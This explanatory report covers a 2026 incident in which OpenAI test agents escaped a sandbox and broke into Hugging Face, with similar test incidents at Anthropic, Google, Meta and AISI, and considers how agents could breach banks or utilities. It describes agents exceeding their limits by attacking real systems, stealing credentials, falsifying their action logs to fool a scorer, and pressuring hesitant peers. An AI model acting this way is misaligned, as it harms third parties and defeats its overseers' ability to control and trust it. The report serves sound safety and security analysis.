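# If an autonomous AI broke into a large bank or an essential utility: consequences and safeguards

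## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An autonomous intrusion occurs when an agent enters a computer system without permission, choosing and carrying out the steps itself. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when agents in a security test run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public to share and download. No person had told them to. In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

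Hugging Face stores software and data, mostly for developers, whereas a large bank stores the account details of millions of people and a power or water company runs equipment that cities need from hour to hour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, raised the possibility of a later breach with worse consequences, at a bank or a hospital. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has reported that the July agents entered a bank or a utility, so any account of what would have happened there is supposition. It starts from the events at Hugging Face, which are unusually well documented.

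Three groups reconstructed the events from different records. Hugging Face used its platform logs and the agent logs it recovered from an outside server. OpenAI used the records of its test systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

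### What OpenAI was testing

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a particular weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve secret data, the "flag", which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI runs tests like this before it releases a model, to find out what the model could do at its most dangerous and what protections it will need, so it left off the safeguards in its customers' versions. These include classifiers that block high-risk hacking and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run.

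OpenAI relied instead on a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems and the internet. The agents inside had no direct internet connection, but they could install software packages from an internal store, JFrog's Artifactory program, which had an outside connection to fetch them. All the agents shared this store, although OpenAI intended each of them to work alone.

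Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. Both traits mattered because many of the tasks may have no solution. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever found a solution, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and they rarely gave up. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

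### From the first alert to the break-in

During training runs in May, agents started leaving notes for one another in the package store. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights over the store. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was probing its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

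On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store and it went down. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

The repair lasted about a day. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents got back on the internet, reaching a public bug-tracking site. Late that evening, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting replies and requests of their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

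On 9 July the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. They did not breach Modal's own platform. On 10 July an agent found, in a public dataset, 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. All 14 allowed the holder to read and upload files. The agent posted them to the message board for the others to use.

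The agents escaped the sandbox through flaws in the package store, including a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker and therefore unfixed). They entered Hugging Face by combining the exposed credentials with flaws in how its servers processed uploaded datasets. Early on 11 July, they obtained some of those servers' internal secrets. At 16:07 that day, an agent ran its first command on a production worker, one of the machines that process data for the live website.

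The agents then moved laterally, which means they spread from the first machine they entered to others on the same or a connected network. The first workers held credentials for other systems, and those systems held more credentials. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one. Their large number helped, because when one agent found a way in, it described the method on the board, and hundreds of others dropped what they were doing and tried it. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions, most of which failed. That failure rate would have wasted weeks of a human team's time, but it did little to slow the agents, since another agent was usually trying something else at the same time.

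The attack lost most of its force for a reason nobody has explained. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that morning all eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped too. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Late on 12 July the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network, and in the first hour of 13 July they copied source code through it. Hugging Face locked them out later that day.

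Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know whose. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. The agents were OpenAI's own, and they were still running. They had turned back to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July, while they were taking over a research cluster there, an alert led staff to stop the test. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

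### What the agents took and what they left alone

Security specialists classify the damage from an intrusion by whether it affects the secrecy of data (confidentiality), the correctness of data (integrity) or the working of the service (availability). Almost all of the damage at Hugging Face was to confidentiality.

The agents ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one production machine and copied four private code repositories. They also collected credentials, including keys to production databases, the private network, the staff messaging platform and dozens of outside services. Hugging Face's investigators, whose findings are reported in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a closely related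 test. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. Elsewhere on the internet, the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts, they did nothing beyond reading data.

The agents put some of the private data in public datasets. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of private test data, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and OpenAI does not describe those rows as encrypted. The agents seem to have chosen public pages so that other agents could easily collect the files, not to publish the data, but the motive makes little difference to the data's owner.

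Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and it verified that its published software was clean. Other developers build on those files, so a hidden change could have spread widely. The agents were able to make changes, however. They started their own privileged programs in two connected clusters, and on 13 July they modified a private source-code repository and submitted the change as a draft, which nobody merged or released.

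The two companies describe only one outage, which occurred at OpenAI on 4 July, when the package store failed. The agents had overloaded it with heavy use, even though they depended on it for their messages and their route to the internet.

### A narrow goal

OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to ExploitGym, which they had inferred might be stored there. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving it and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Hugging Face also concluded from its logs that the models were after the solutions.

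Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for taking a shortcut. To fool the scorer, they also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain such forgeries, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell.

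The second account deserves more weight because it rests on evidence that Hugging Face never had. However, because the transcripts were so long, the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the reading, and they found a number of errors in its work. But OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in August, and added that the version of the test it was running never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have handed in their flags on the first night, and breaking into another company did not raise their scores.

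On either account, the agents were trying to get a pass mark, and they were aware of what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and, a few words later, "Yet goal solution." When another hesitated over the harm it might do to real infrastructure, a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

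The harm, then, was incidental to the goal. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical timeline, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He pointed out that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems used a rehearsal mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

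The agents left Hugging Face's systems largely unchanged at least partly because altering them would not have helped any agent pass the test. They had already prepared easier versions of many of the programs that ExploitGym had set them to attack, and they wanted to swap these in if Hugging Face's servers were running the originals. One of the leading coordinators among the agents pursued this possibility, but the agents sent to check found no connection, and the coordinator appears to have dropped the idea. An agent whose task did depend on altering a record or a setting would have had a reason to alter it, so it would be risky to assume that the agents' restraint reflected a settled habit of caution.

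Hugging Face could also replace most of what it lost. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and rotated the stolen credentials, which means cancelling them and issuing new ones. They advised users to do the same with their own access tokens. JFrog fixed the flaw in the package store that had given the agents their way to the internet. Cancelling a stolen credential makes it useless, but nothing similar can undo the copying of four repositories of source code and a private archive. Those copies held a technology company's software and material from security tests, with very little about any private person.

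## How an AI agent could come to enter a bank or a utility

A bank or a utility would have far more to lose than Hugging Face did. An AI agent could enter one in three ways. An agent under test could stray outside the test in pursuit of its goal, as happened in July. An agent that a customer or supplier has let in could exceed the access they gave it. Or a criminal group or government could use an agent to attack the bank or utility. The best-documented break-ins of 2026 come from tests. The AI companies have named few of the organisations their models entered, and have not described any of them as a bank or a utility.

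### Agents that stray during a test

On this route, a developer or testing firm starts the agent and gives it a hacking exercise to complete. In the two months after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, the public learned that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also entered real organisations' systems during tests, and that OpenAI had had another case. Irregular, a security firm that AI companies hire to test unreleased models, built the exercises in all of these cases. A typical exercise asked the model to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. Irregular confirmed in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some models had then attacked real systems.

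Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases involving its Claude models, and Anthropic later added a fourth. OpenAI (2026) reported its own case in August. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) covers three break-ins by Google's Gemini. AAP's *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* covers one by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

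| Model | What led it to a real target | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It tried to abort its task and could not | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which a security company's scanner installed | Stole the company's credentials and used them to enter its database |
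| Anthropic research model | It could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| OpenAI model | A real website had the same name as the fictional target | Exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials |
| Gemini | A real company had the same name as the fictional target | Guessed passwords at one company, used publicly exposed logins at two others, then stopped |
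| Muse Spark 1.1 | The test environment was open to the internet by mistake | Exploited a flaw and changed the company's internal systems |

Irregular says that a single problem was behind the cases at all four companies. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore treats them as a failure to manage a supplier rather than as four separate signs of what the models can do. That is a fair account of how the models got onto the internet, but it does not explain why they attacked what they found there, or why some continued after they had good evidence that the targets were real.

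Anthropic has changed its explanation of why its models attacked real systems. In July it wrote that the models had believed the systems were part of the exercise. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, editing the evidence each time. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model stopped on its own in the original run but kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack it. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

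Reaching a real bank's website might therefore not be enough to stop an agent like Mythos 5. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, they were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident, after deliberately giving agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

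In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Banks and utilities use open-source software, so malicious code in a popular project could reach them even if no agent had targeted them.

Nobody has published a full count of such incidents. In August, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), and Google's cases came to light the following month. Irregular's own review gave no total, as Centers (2026) pointed out in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*. Victims may not know they were breached. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations in its first disclosure,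 and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Why an agent under test might enter a bank

An agent taking a hacking test would seem to have no reason to break into a bank, since a bank does not hold the test's answers. The July attack partly supports this objection, because the agents went to Hugging Face for material about their test and largely ignored its other customers' content.

The Irregular cases are harder to reconcile with it. The companies that Opus 4.7, Gemini and OpenAI's model attacked were connected to the tests only by a coincidence of name. A test designer who invents a bank or a power company could just as easily pick a name that a real one uses. Tests set in industrial plants already exist, and a developer that wants to sell its models to banks has good reason to write tests about banking.

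An agent can also get into an organisation's systems without targeting it. Mythos 5 had not identified the security company as a target when it uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them could have belonged to a bank or a bank's software supplier.

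Agents under test have also tried to get things they needed to complete a task, which can lead an agent with a purely technical task to turn to financial services for money. In one small example, Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account on PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it found a free email service instead.

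The July agents did something similar with computing and storage. According to OpenAI, besides the application on Modal, they used an online storage customer's account to keep stolen credentials and attack files. They were not targeting either customer. An agent could do the same with an exposed application or account belonging to a bank or utility that rents computing from a cloud company. The agent would then be inside a small part of the bank's or utility's systems.

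These replies show that an accidental intrusion at a bank is possible, but not that it is likely at any particular bank. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found four incidents across seven runs. The models in the Irregular tests mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials and well-known flaws, which a carefully run bank should have fewer of. Hundreds of agents working together for days, as in July, would test its defences much more severely.

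### Agents that customers or suppliers let in

An agent on this route has an ordinary task that requires access to the bank, and it enters with a login someone has given it. A customer might ask it to pay a bill or sort out a budget, or a supplier might use it to maintain software.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in October, reported that major US banks were already detecting third-party AI agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their own login details. Most banks require people to log in themselves, so this breaks their rules, but it is not a break-in. Mills's sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

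Banks often cannot tell whether an agent has a customer's authorisation or got into the account without it, and one executive told Mills that their bank struggled with this. Morgan Stanley has started to block third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks have allowed, or are moving towards allowing, read-only access, which lets an agent view an account but not move money.

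The report relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no figures for the number of agents or any losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". So the report is good evidence that agents are operating in bank accounts, but weaker evidence that they are acting against their users' instructions.

An agent with a customer's login could normally reach only that customer's money and records. To reach more, it would have to find a flaw in the bank's own systems. OpenAI's agents found and used such a flaw in OpenAI's systems before the July attack. They all shared an ordinary login to the company's package store, but the store would accept a forged request for a new login and return a valid one with administrator rights.

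Those agents were taking part in a hacking test, unlike an agent paying a bill. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and its public products have safeguards that the tests left out. But it has seen an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, use low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' credentials.

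A supplier's agent would worry a security team more than a customer's, because suppliers often need access to many systems. A contractor's agent that updates a bank's software or helps maintain a water company's pumps could start with permissions that the July agents had to steal. A utility customer's login usually gives access to little more than a billing account, so suppliers are the more plausible way into a utility. This is supposition, as neither Mills nor the AI companies describe a supplier's agent overstepping its access at a bank or a utility.

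### Agents directed by criminals or states

A criminal or a government agency can deliberately use an AI agent to target a bank or a utility. Criminals might want money, or customer records that they can sell or hold to ransom. They might also threaten to cut off a utility's service unless it pays. A government might want intelligence, or the ability to disrupt another country's power or water in a crisis. The intrusion would still be autonomous if a person only named the target and the agent worked out the rest.

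Attackers already use AI for parts of this work. In May, Google said it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's software (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). By September, according to SiliconANGLE, Google's threat intelligence team had found attackers letting AI models make decisions over several steps, but it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against a real target. An espionage group with alleged links to China had tried unsuccessfully to build one with Gemini to automate the early stages of an intrusion, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved.

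Google is well placed to notice misuse of Gemini, which runs on its own servers. It is much less likely to notice misuse of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and users can strip out the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called removing the safeguards "trivial" in the Axios article *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*.

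Experts interviewed by Axios expected that within months open models would match what OpenAI's agents had done. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future thought that ransomware gangs, intelligence agencies and even a lone operator with rented computers could soon have these abilities. In October the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap holds, open models will match the hacking ability of July 2026's leading models in January or February 2027.

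A wave of autonomous attacks will not necessarily begin on that date. The July attack took hundreds of agents, and an attacker would have to pay for comparable computing. Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, told Axios that he expected hackers to spend the next few months making their existing operations cheaper and faster before trying anything new. If he is right, banks and utilities would first see more of the attacks they already face.

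### How far models get inside a company network

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to a summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

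OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single hacking skills, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025. Neither model completed a separate range that simulates an industrial control system.

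An attacker can run many copies of a model that succeeds in only 3 of 10 attempts. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Attempts against a real company would not be independent, because a clumsy one might alert the defenders and make the others more likely to fail. AISI's ranges do not yet reproduce all the defences of a real network, so in that respect the scores overstate the models' ability to break into one.

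On the other hand, the scores date from the spring, and both developers have since built newer models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The July agents also broke into a real company's live systems while staff were defending them. Together, the tests and the July attack suggest that leading models can take over an ordinary company's network at least some of the time. Neither shows how these models would fare against a large bank, which probably spends much more on security.

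### The links of the July attack at a bank or a utility

The July agents succeeded because four weaknesses were present together: exposed credentials, a service that opened outsiders' files, overly broad permissions, and connected networks. People outside a bank or utility cannot see which of these weaknesses it has, so any comparison with the July case is a guess based on the work such organisations do.

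Exposed credentials are the most common of the four in the 2026 cases. The agents found Hugging Face logins in a public dataset, Gemini found logins in a public code repository, and Anthropic's research model read credentials from a debugging page that a company had left open to the internet. Programmers and contractors at banks and utilities can make the same mistake. A second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone, would make a stolen password less useful, but it often does not protect the keys that programs use to connect to each other, because no person is there to enter a code.

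The agents got into Hugging Face's servers through a feature that previews each uploaded dataset. One agent uploaded a file in a format that can load its contents from another location, and pointed it at a file on the server. The preview then displayed the server's settings, including credentials. Agents later hid a command in a dataset's metadata, and the server ran it.

Banks also have to open files from strangers, including identity documents, payslips and lists of payments from business customers. A utility might receive photographs of meters, applications to connect solar panels and drawings from contractors. Most of these files are simpler than Hugging Face's datasets and so have fewer places to hide a command, but the software that reads them can still have flaws.

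How far an agent gets after that depends on what the first machine is allowed to do. One agent used a Hugging Face server's own credential, which had loose permissions, to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. With that secret it could list about 54 clusters and see inside one of them as an administrator would. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took temporary credentials from a different server and tried to read more widely, but tighter permissions stopped it. At a bank, an agent that took over the machine that opens customers' payslips could reach the customer database if that machine also held a key to it.

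The July agents got the rest of the way by using connections between networks, such as Hugging Face's private network. Large banks have many such connections, to branches, staff working from home and the companies that process their payments. A utility has these office connections and also operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. An agent that entered through the billing website would reach that equipment only if the utility, or a supplier's remote access, had linked its office and OT networks.

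## What the theft of a large bank's customer data would do

An agent that reached a large bank's customer database would find detailed records about private people, which Hugging Face hardly held. A bank can cancel a stolen password, as Hugging Face did with its credentials, but it can't change a customer's date of birth.

### What a bank holds and what it can replace

A bank collects a customer's name, address, date of birth and national identity number when it opens an account, and it records every payment after that. If the customer borrows, it also keeps details of their income and debts.

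The 2019 theft from Capital One, a large US bank and credit card issuer, shows how much customer data a single intruder can take. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022), the hacker took some combination of names, contact details, dates of birth, incomes, credit scores, balances and payment histories, along with fragments of transactions from 23 days spread over three years. For a minority of customers, the theft also exposed identity numbers or bank accounts. PBS's *What you need to know about the Capital One data breach* put the totals at 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank accounts, and Capital One also counted about 1 million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers.

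How long a theft stays dangerous depends largely on whether the bank or the customer can replace the data.

| Kind of data | Can anyone replace it? | What a criminal could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, login tokens and the bank's own keys | Yes, often within minutes | Enter accounts or systems |
| Card numbers and security codes | Yes, by issuing a new card | Make purchases |
| Account numbers | Yes, but the customer has to redirect wages and bills | Attempt withdrawals, or pose as the bank |
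| National identity numbers | Rarely | Borrow in the customer's name |
| Dates of birth and past addresses | No | Pass identity checks |
| Income, balances and payment history | No | Choose victims, deceive them or blackmail them |

A bank that notices a theft quickly can deal with the loss of the data at the top of the table. In a separate and much smaller incident, Capital One told a customer in its *Notice of Data Breach* that their name, debit card number and security code had leaked. A new card makes the old number and code useless. The data at the bottom of the table stays useful to thieves for years. Payment history is also the most revealing data a bank has, because it can show which clinic a customer visits, which causes they support and whether they gamble.

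### From a copied record to harm

Someone has to use a copied record to take money from its owner, and what they can do depends on which data it contains.

With a card number or a login, a criminal can spend from a customer's existing account. A criminal without the password may know enough about the customer to persuade the bank's staff to reset it, and so take over the account. Misuse of existing accounts is the most common kind of identity theft. For 85% of victims in 2016, the most recent incident involved misuse of only one type of existing account, according to *Data Breaches* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Such misuse is also the easiest kind to put right. The bank can block the card or login, and US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50.

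With an identity number and a date of birth, a criminal can borrow in the customer's name, and the customer may hear of the loan only when the lender demands repayment. Criminals also use such data to claim other people's tax refunds, government benefits or medical care. Some organisations have made this easier by checking identity with questions about a person's credit history. PYMNTS's *GAO* quotes a warning from the US Government Accountability Office that thieves could answer those questions with data stolen from Equifax, a credit bureau that lost the records of about 147 million people in 2017.

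Balances and payments help a criminal deceive the customer directly, because a caller who can name a customer's last three purchases sounds like the bank. After the 2019 theft, Capital One warned its Canadian customers about scam emails that posed as messages from the bank. Writing a personal message to each of several million people used to take too much work, but an AI model can do it cheaply. Laura Spiekerman, a cofounder of the fraud-prevention firm Alloy, argued in Axios' *AI's threat to your money* that AI is making fraud "so convincing and so cheap" that people need to rethink how they store money. She has a commercial interest in the claim, but the fall in cost is hard to dispute.

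Criminals or governments can use the same records for blackmail. Katie Benner of the New York Times wrote, in an article excerpted by ComplexDiscovery, that the Equifax data could reveal which American officials were under financial stress and so open to bribery or blackmail.

Account takeover, false loans, scams and blackmail require someone who means to do harm, who might be the thief, a buyer, or a stranger who finds a public copy. Other harms occur even if nobody misuses the data. Customers lose privacy as soon as someone with no right to the records can read them, and they will spend time checking their accounts and worrying about them. The bank must also notify its customers and answer to its regulators. An agent with no interest in money could cause these other harms by itself, and fraud and blackmail would follow if a criminal obtained the data it had copied.

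### How an agent could publish the records by accident

The July agents used public pages to pass private files to one another and to control the machines they had broken into. On 11 July an agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the program fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. When it started on a new machine, it also uploaded temporary credentials and some of the contents of a database, before any agent had decided whether they were useful.

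That evening a different agent, with no access to the servers, downloaded four of the result files. OpenAI does not mention any encryption, so anyone else who found the dataset could probably have read the files too.

The agents also sent results through public paste sites, where anyone can post text, and through a service that takes screenshots of web pages. They had the screenshot service display the data on a page, then read it back from the image. They did this to get around limits on their internet connection. If the data had been bank records, the operator of each service might have kept a copy without knowing it.

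An agent inside a bank could face the same problem if it had a file too large to send by the routes open to it, or a result that another agent needed. It could solve this by using a public repository, but that would put a table of customers on the open internet. Encryption would help only if the key stayed secret, and the July agents shared secrets freely. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol found a Hugging Face server credential on the message board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset. Similarly, if one agent at a bank found a database key and shared it, hundreds of others could gain access.

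It is less clear that an agent would copy customer records. The July agents largely ignored unrelated customers' content, but Claude Opus 4.7 took user data in bulk during its test, and the program on Hugging Face's servers collected database contents automatically. An agent that gathers whatever it can reach and sorts it later would take customer records too.

Files scattered in this way would also be hard to recover. The Capital One hacker kept her copies on her own computer, so the FBI could look for them in one house. The July agents left material on Hugging Face, in a storage account at another company and in OpenAI's own package store. Investigators can delete the copies they find in such places, but cannot be sure nobody downloaded one earlier.

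### Bank records in a developer's logs or training data

AI developers keep logs of what their agents read and do. If an agent opened a customer's bank record, the record would normally go into the log, and the developer would hold private data it never asked for. The bank would want the developer to delete the data, but investigators would want it to keep the log, because logs allowed OpenAI and outside researchers to reconstruct the July attack. During the investigation, the developer's staff, outside evaluators and any AI model they used to search the logs could read customers' records.

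This would do less harm than a sale to criminals, provided that the developer protected its logs well. But material left over from one intrusion can help with the next, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. Agents running on a different model found a signing key and login-forging code that earlier agents had left in the package store, in an area that could be read without a login. They used these to make themselves administrators again. Those files were in shared storage rather than in logs, but a log containing customers' logins would pose the same danger if agents could reach it.

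A model might also memorise some bank records if they appeared in its training text, and later repeat them to a stranger. This could happen in reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model to repeat what scored well. The attack on Hugging Face took place during tests, not training, but in a training run in May an agent had already used somebody's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file, so outside credentials can turn up in training too. The model would be much less likely to memorise a customer's record that appeared once than a password that hundreds of agents had copied to one another.

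A developer can delete a log but cannot reliably remove a single record from a trained model. The safest course would be to withdraw the model and return to a version from before the intrusion. OpenAI did something similar for security reasons on 25 July, when it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and the models derived from it. OpenAI has not reported finding private individuals' financial records in its training data, so this problem is still hypothetical.

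### What happened after Capital One and Equifax

People carried out the two best-known thefts of American financial records, in 2017 and 2019, without AI agents. They used methods similar to those in the July attack.

Paige Thompson, the former Amazon engineer who hacked Capital One, wrote a script that scanned millions of internet addresses belonging to customers of Amazon's cloud service, looking for badly configured systems. She queried those systems for their credentials, then used the credentials to log in and download the data they gave access to. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), an appeals court ruling on her sentence, records that she got credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30. Capital One's *Frequently asked questions* (2022) dates the theft to 22 and 23 March 2019. The bank learned of it only in July, from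 a security researcher to whom Thompson had sent links to the data and threats to distribute it.

The theft exposed the data of about 106 million people, according to the Associated Press' *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020). The OCC (2020), which regulates national banks in the US, fined Capital One $80 million because it had not properly assessed the risks before moving its systems to the cloud and had been slow to correct the weaknesses. The bank reported spending more than $100 million on its response, according to ORX News. It also paid $190 million to settle its American customers' claims. The settlement gave them at least three years of identity protection and up to $25,000 each for losses and lost time. Charney Lawyers' *Capital One 2019 Data Breach Class Action* (2026) announced in July that the bank would pay a further $35 million in Canada, if a court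 approved.

Nobody has linked the stolen data to any fraud. Capital One reported in 2022 that the US government believed it had recovered the data and had no evidence that Thompson had used it for fraud or shared it. The judge gave weight to this when sentencing her to time served and probation, and remarked that she had been caught "before she did anything bad". The appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, holding that "the data breaches alone were wrong", and put the total damage to her victims at $40 million or more. If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer whose agent copied a bank's records could not expect to avoid blame by showing that nobody had misused them.

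Equifax holds the borrowing histories that banks consult before they lend, though it is not a bank itself. The FTC (2019), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company learned of a critical software flaw in March 2017 and ordered its staff to fix it within 48 hours, but never checked that they had. Hackers entered through the flaw and found a file with administrators' passwords in plain text. Equifax had not separated its databases from the rest of its network, so the passwords gave the hackers access to far more than the system they had entered. Nobody noticed for months. The hackers took 145.5 million Social Security numbers, the details of 209,000 payment cards, and the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people.

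Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million over the hack. This included $300 million for a consumer fund, $175 million for US states and territories, and a $100 million penalty to a federal agency. Equifax also agreed to pay as much as $125 million more if the fund ran short, which would bring the total to $700 million. The UK's data protection regulator fined it a further £500,000, according to ITPro's *US indicts four Chinese military officials over Equifax hack*.

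Here too the expected wave of fraud did not appear. By February 2020, Krebs on Security (2020), a news site that follows criminal markets closely, had seen no sign of anyone selling a collection of that size. That month the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* reported charges against four members of the Chinese army. Their involvement would likely explain the absence of fraud, because they would want intelligence rather than credit cards. No court has tried the charges.

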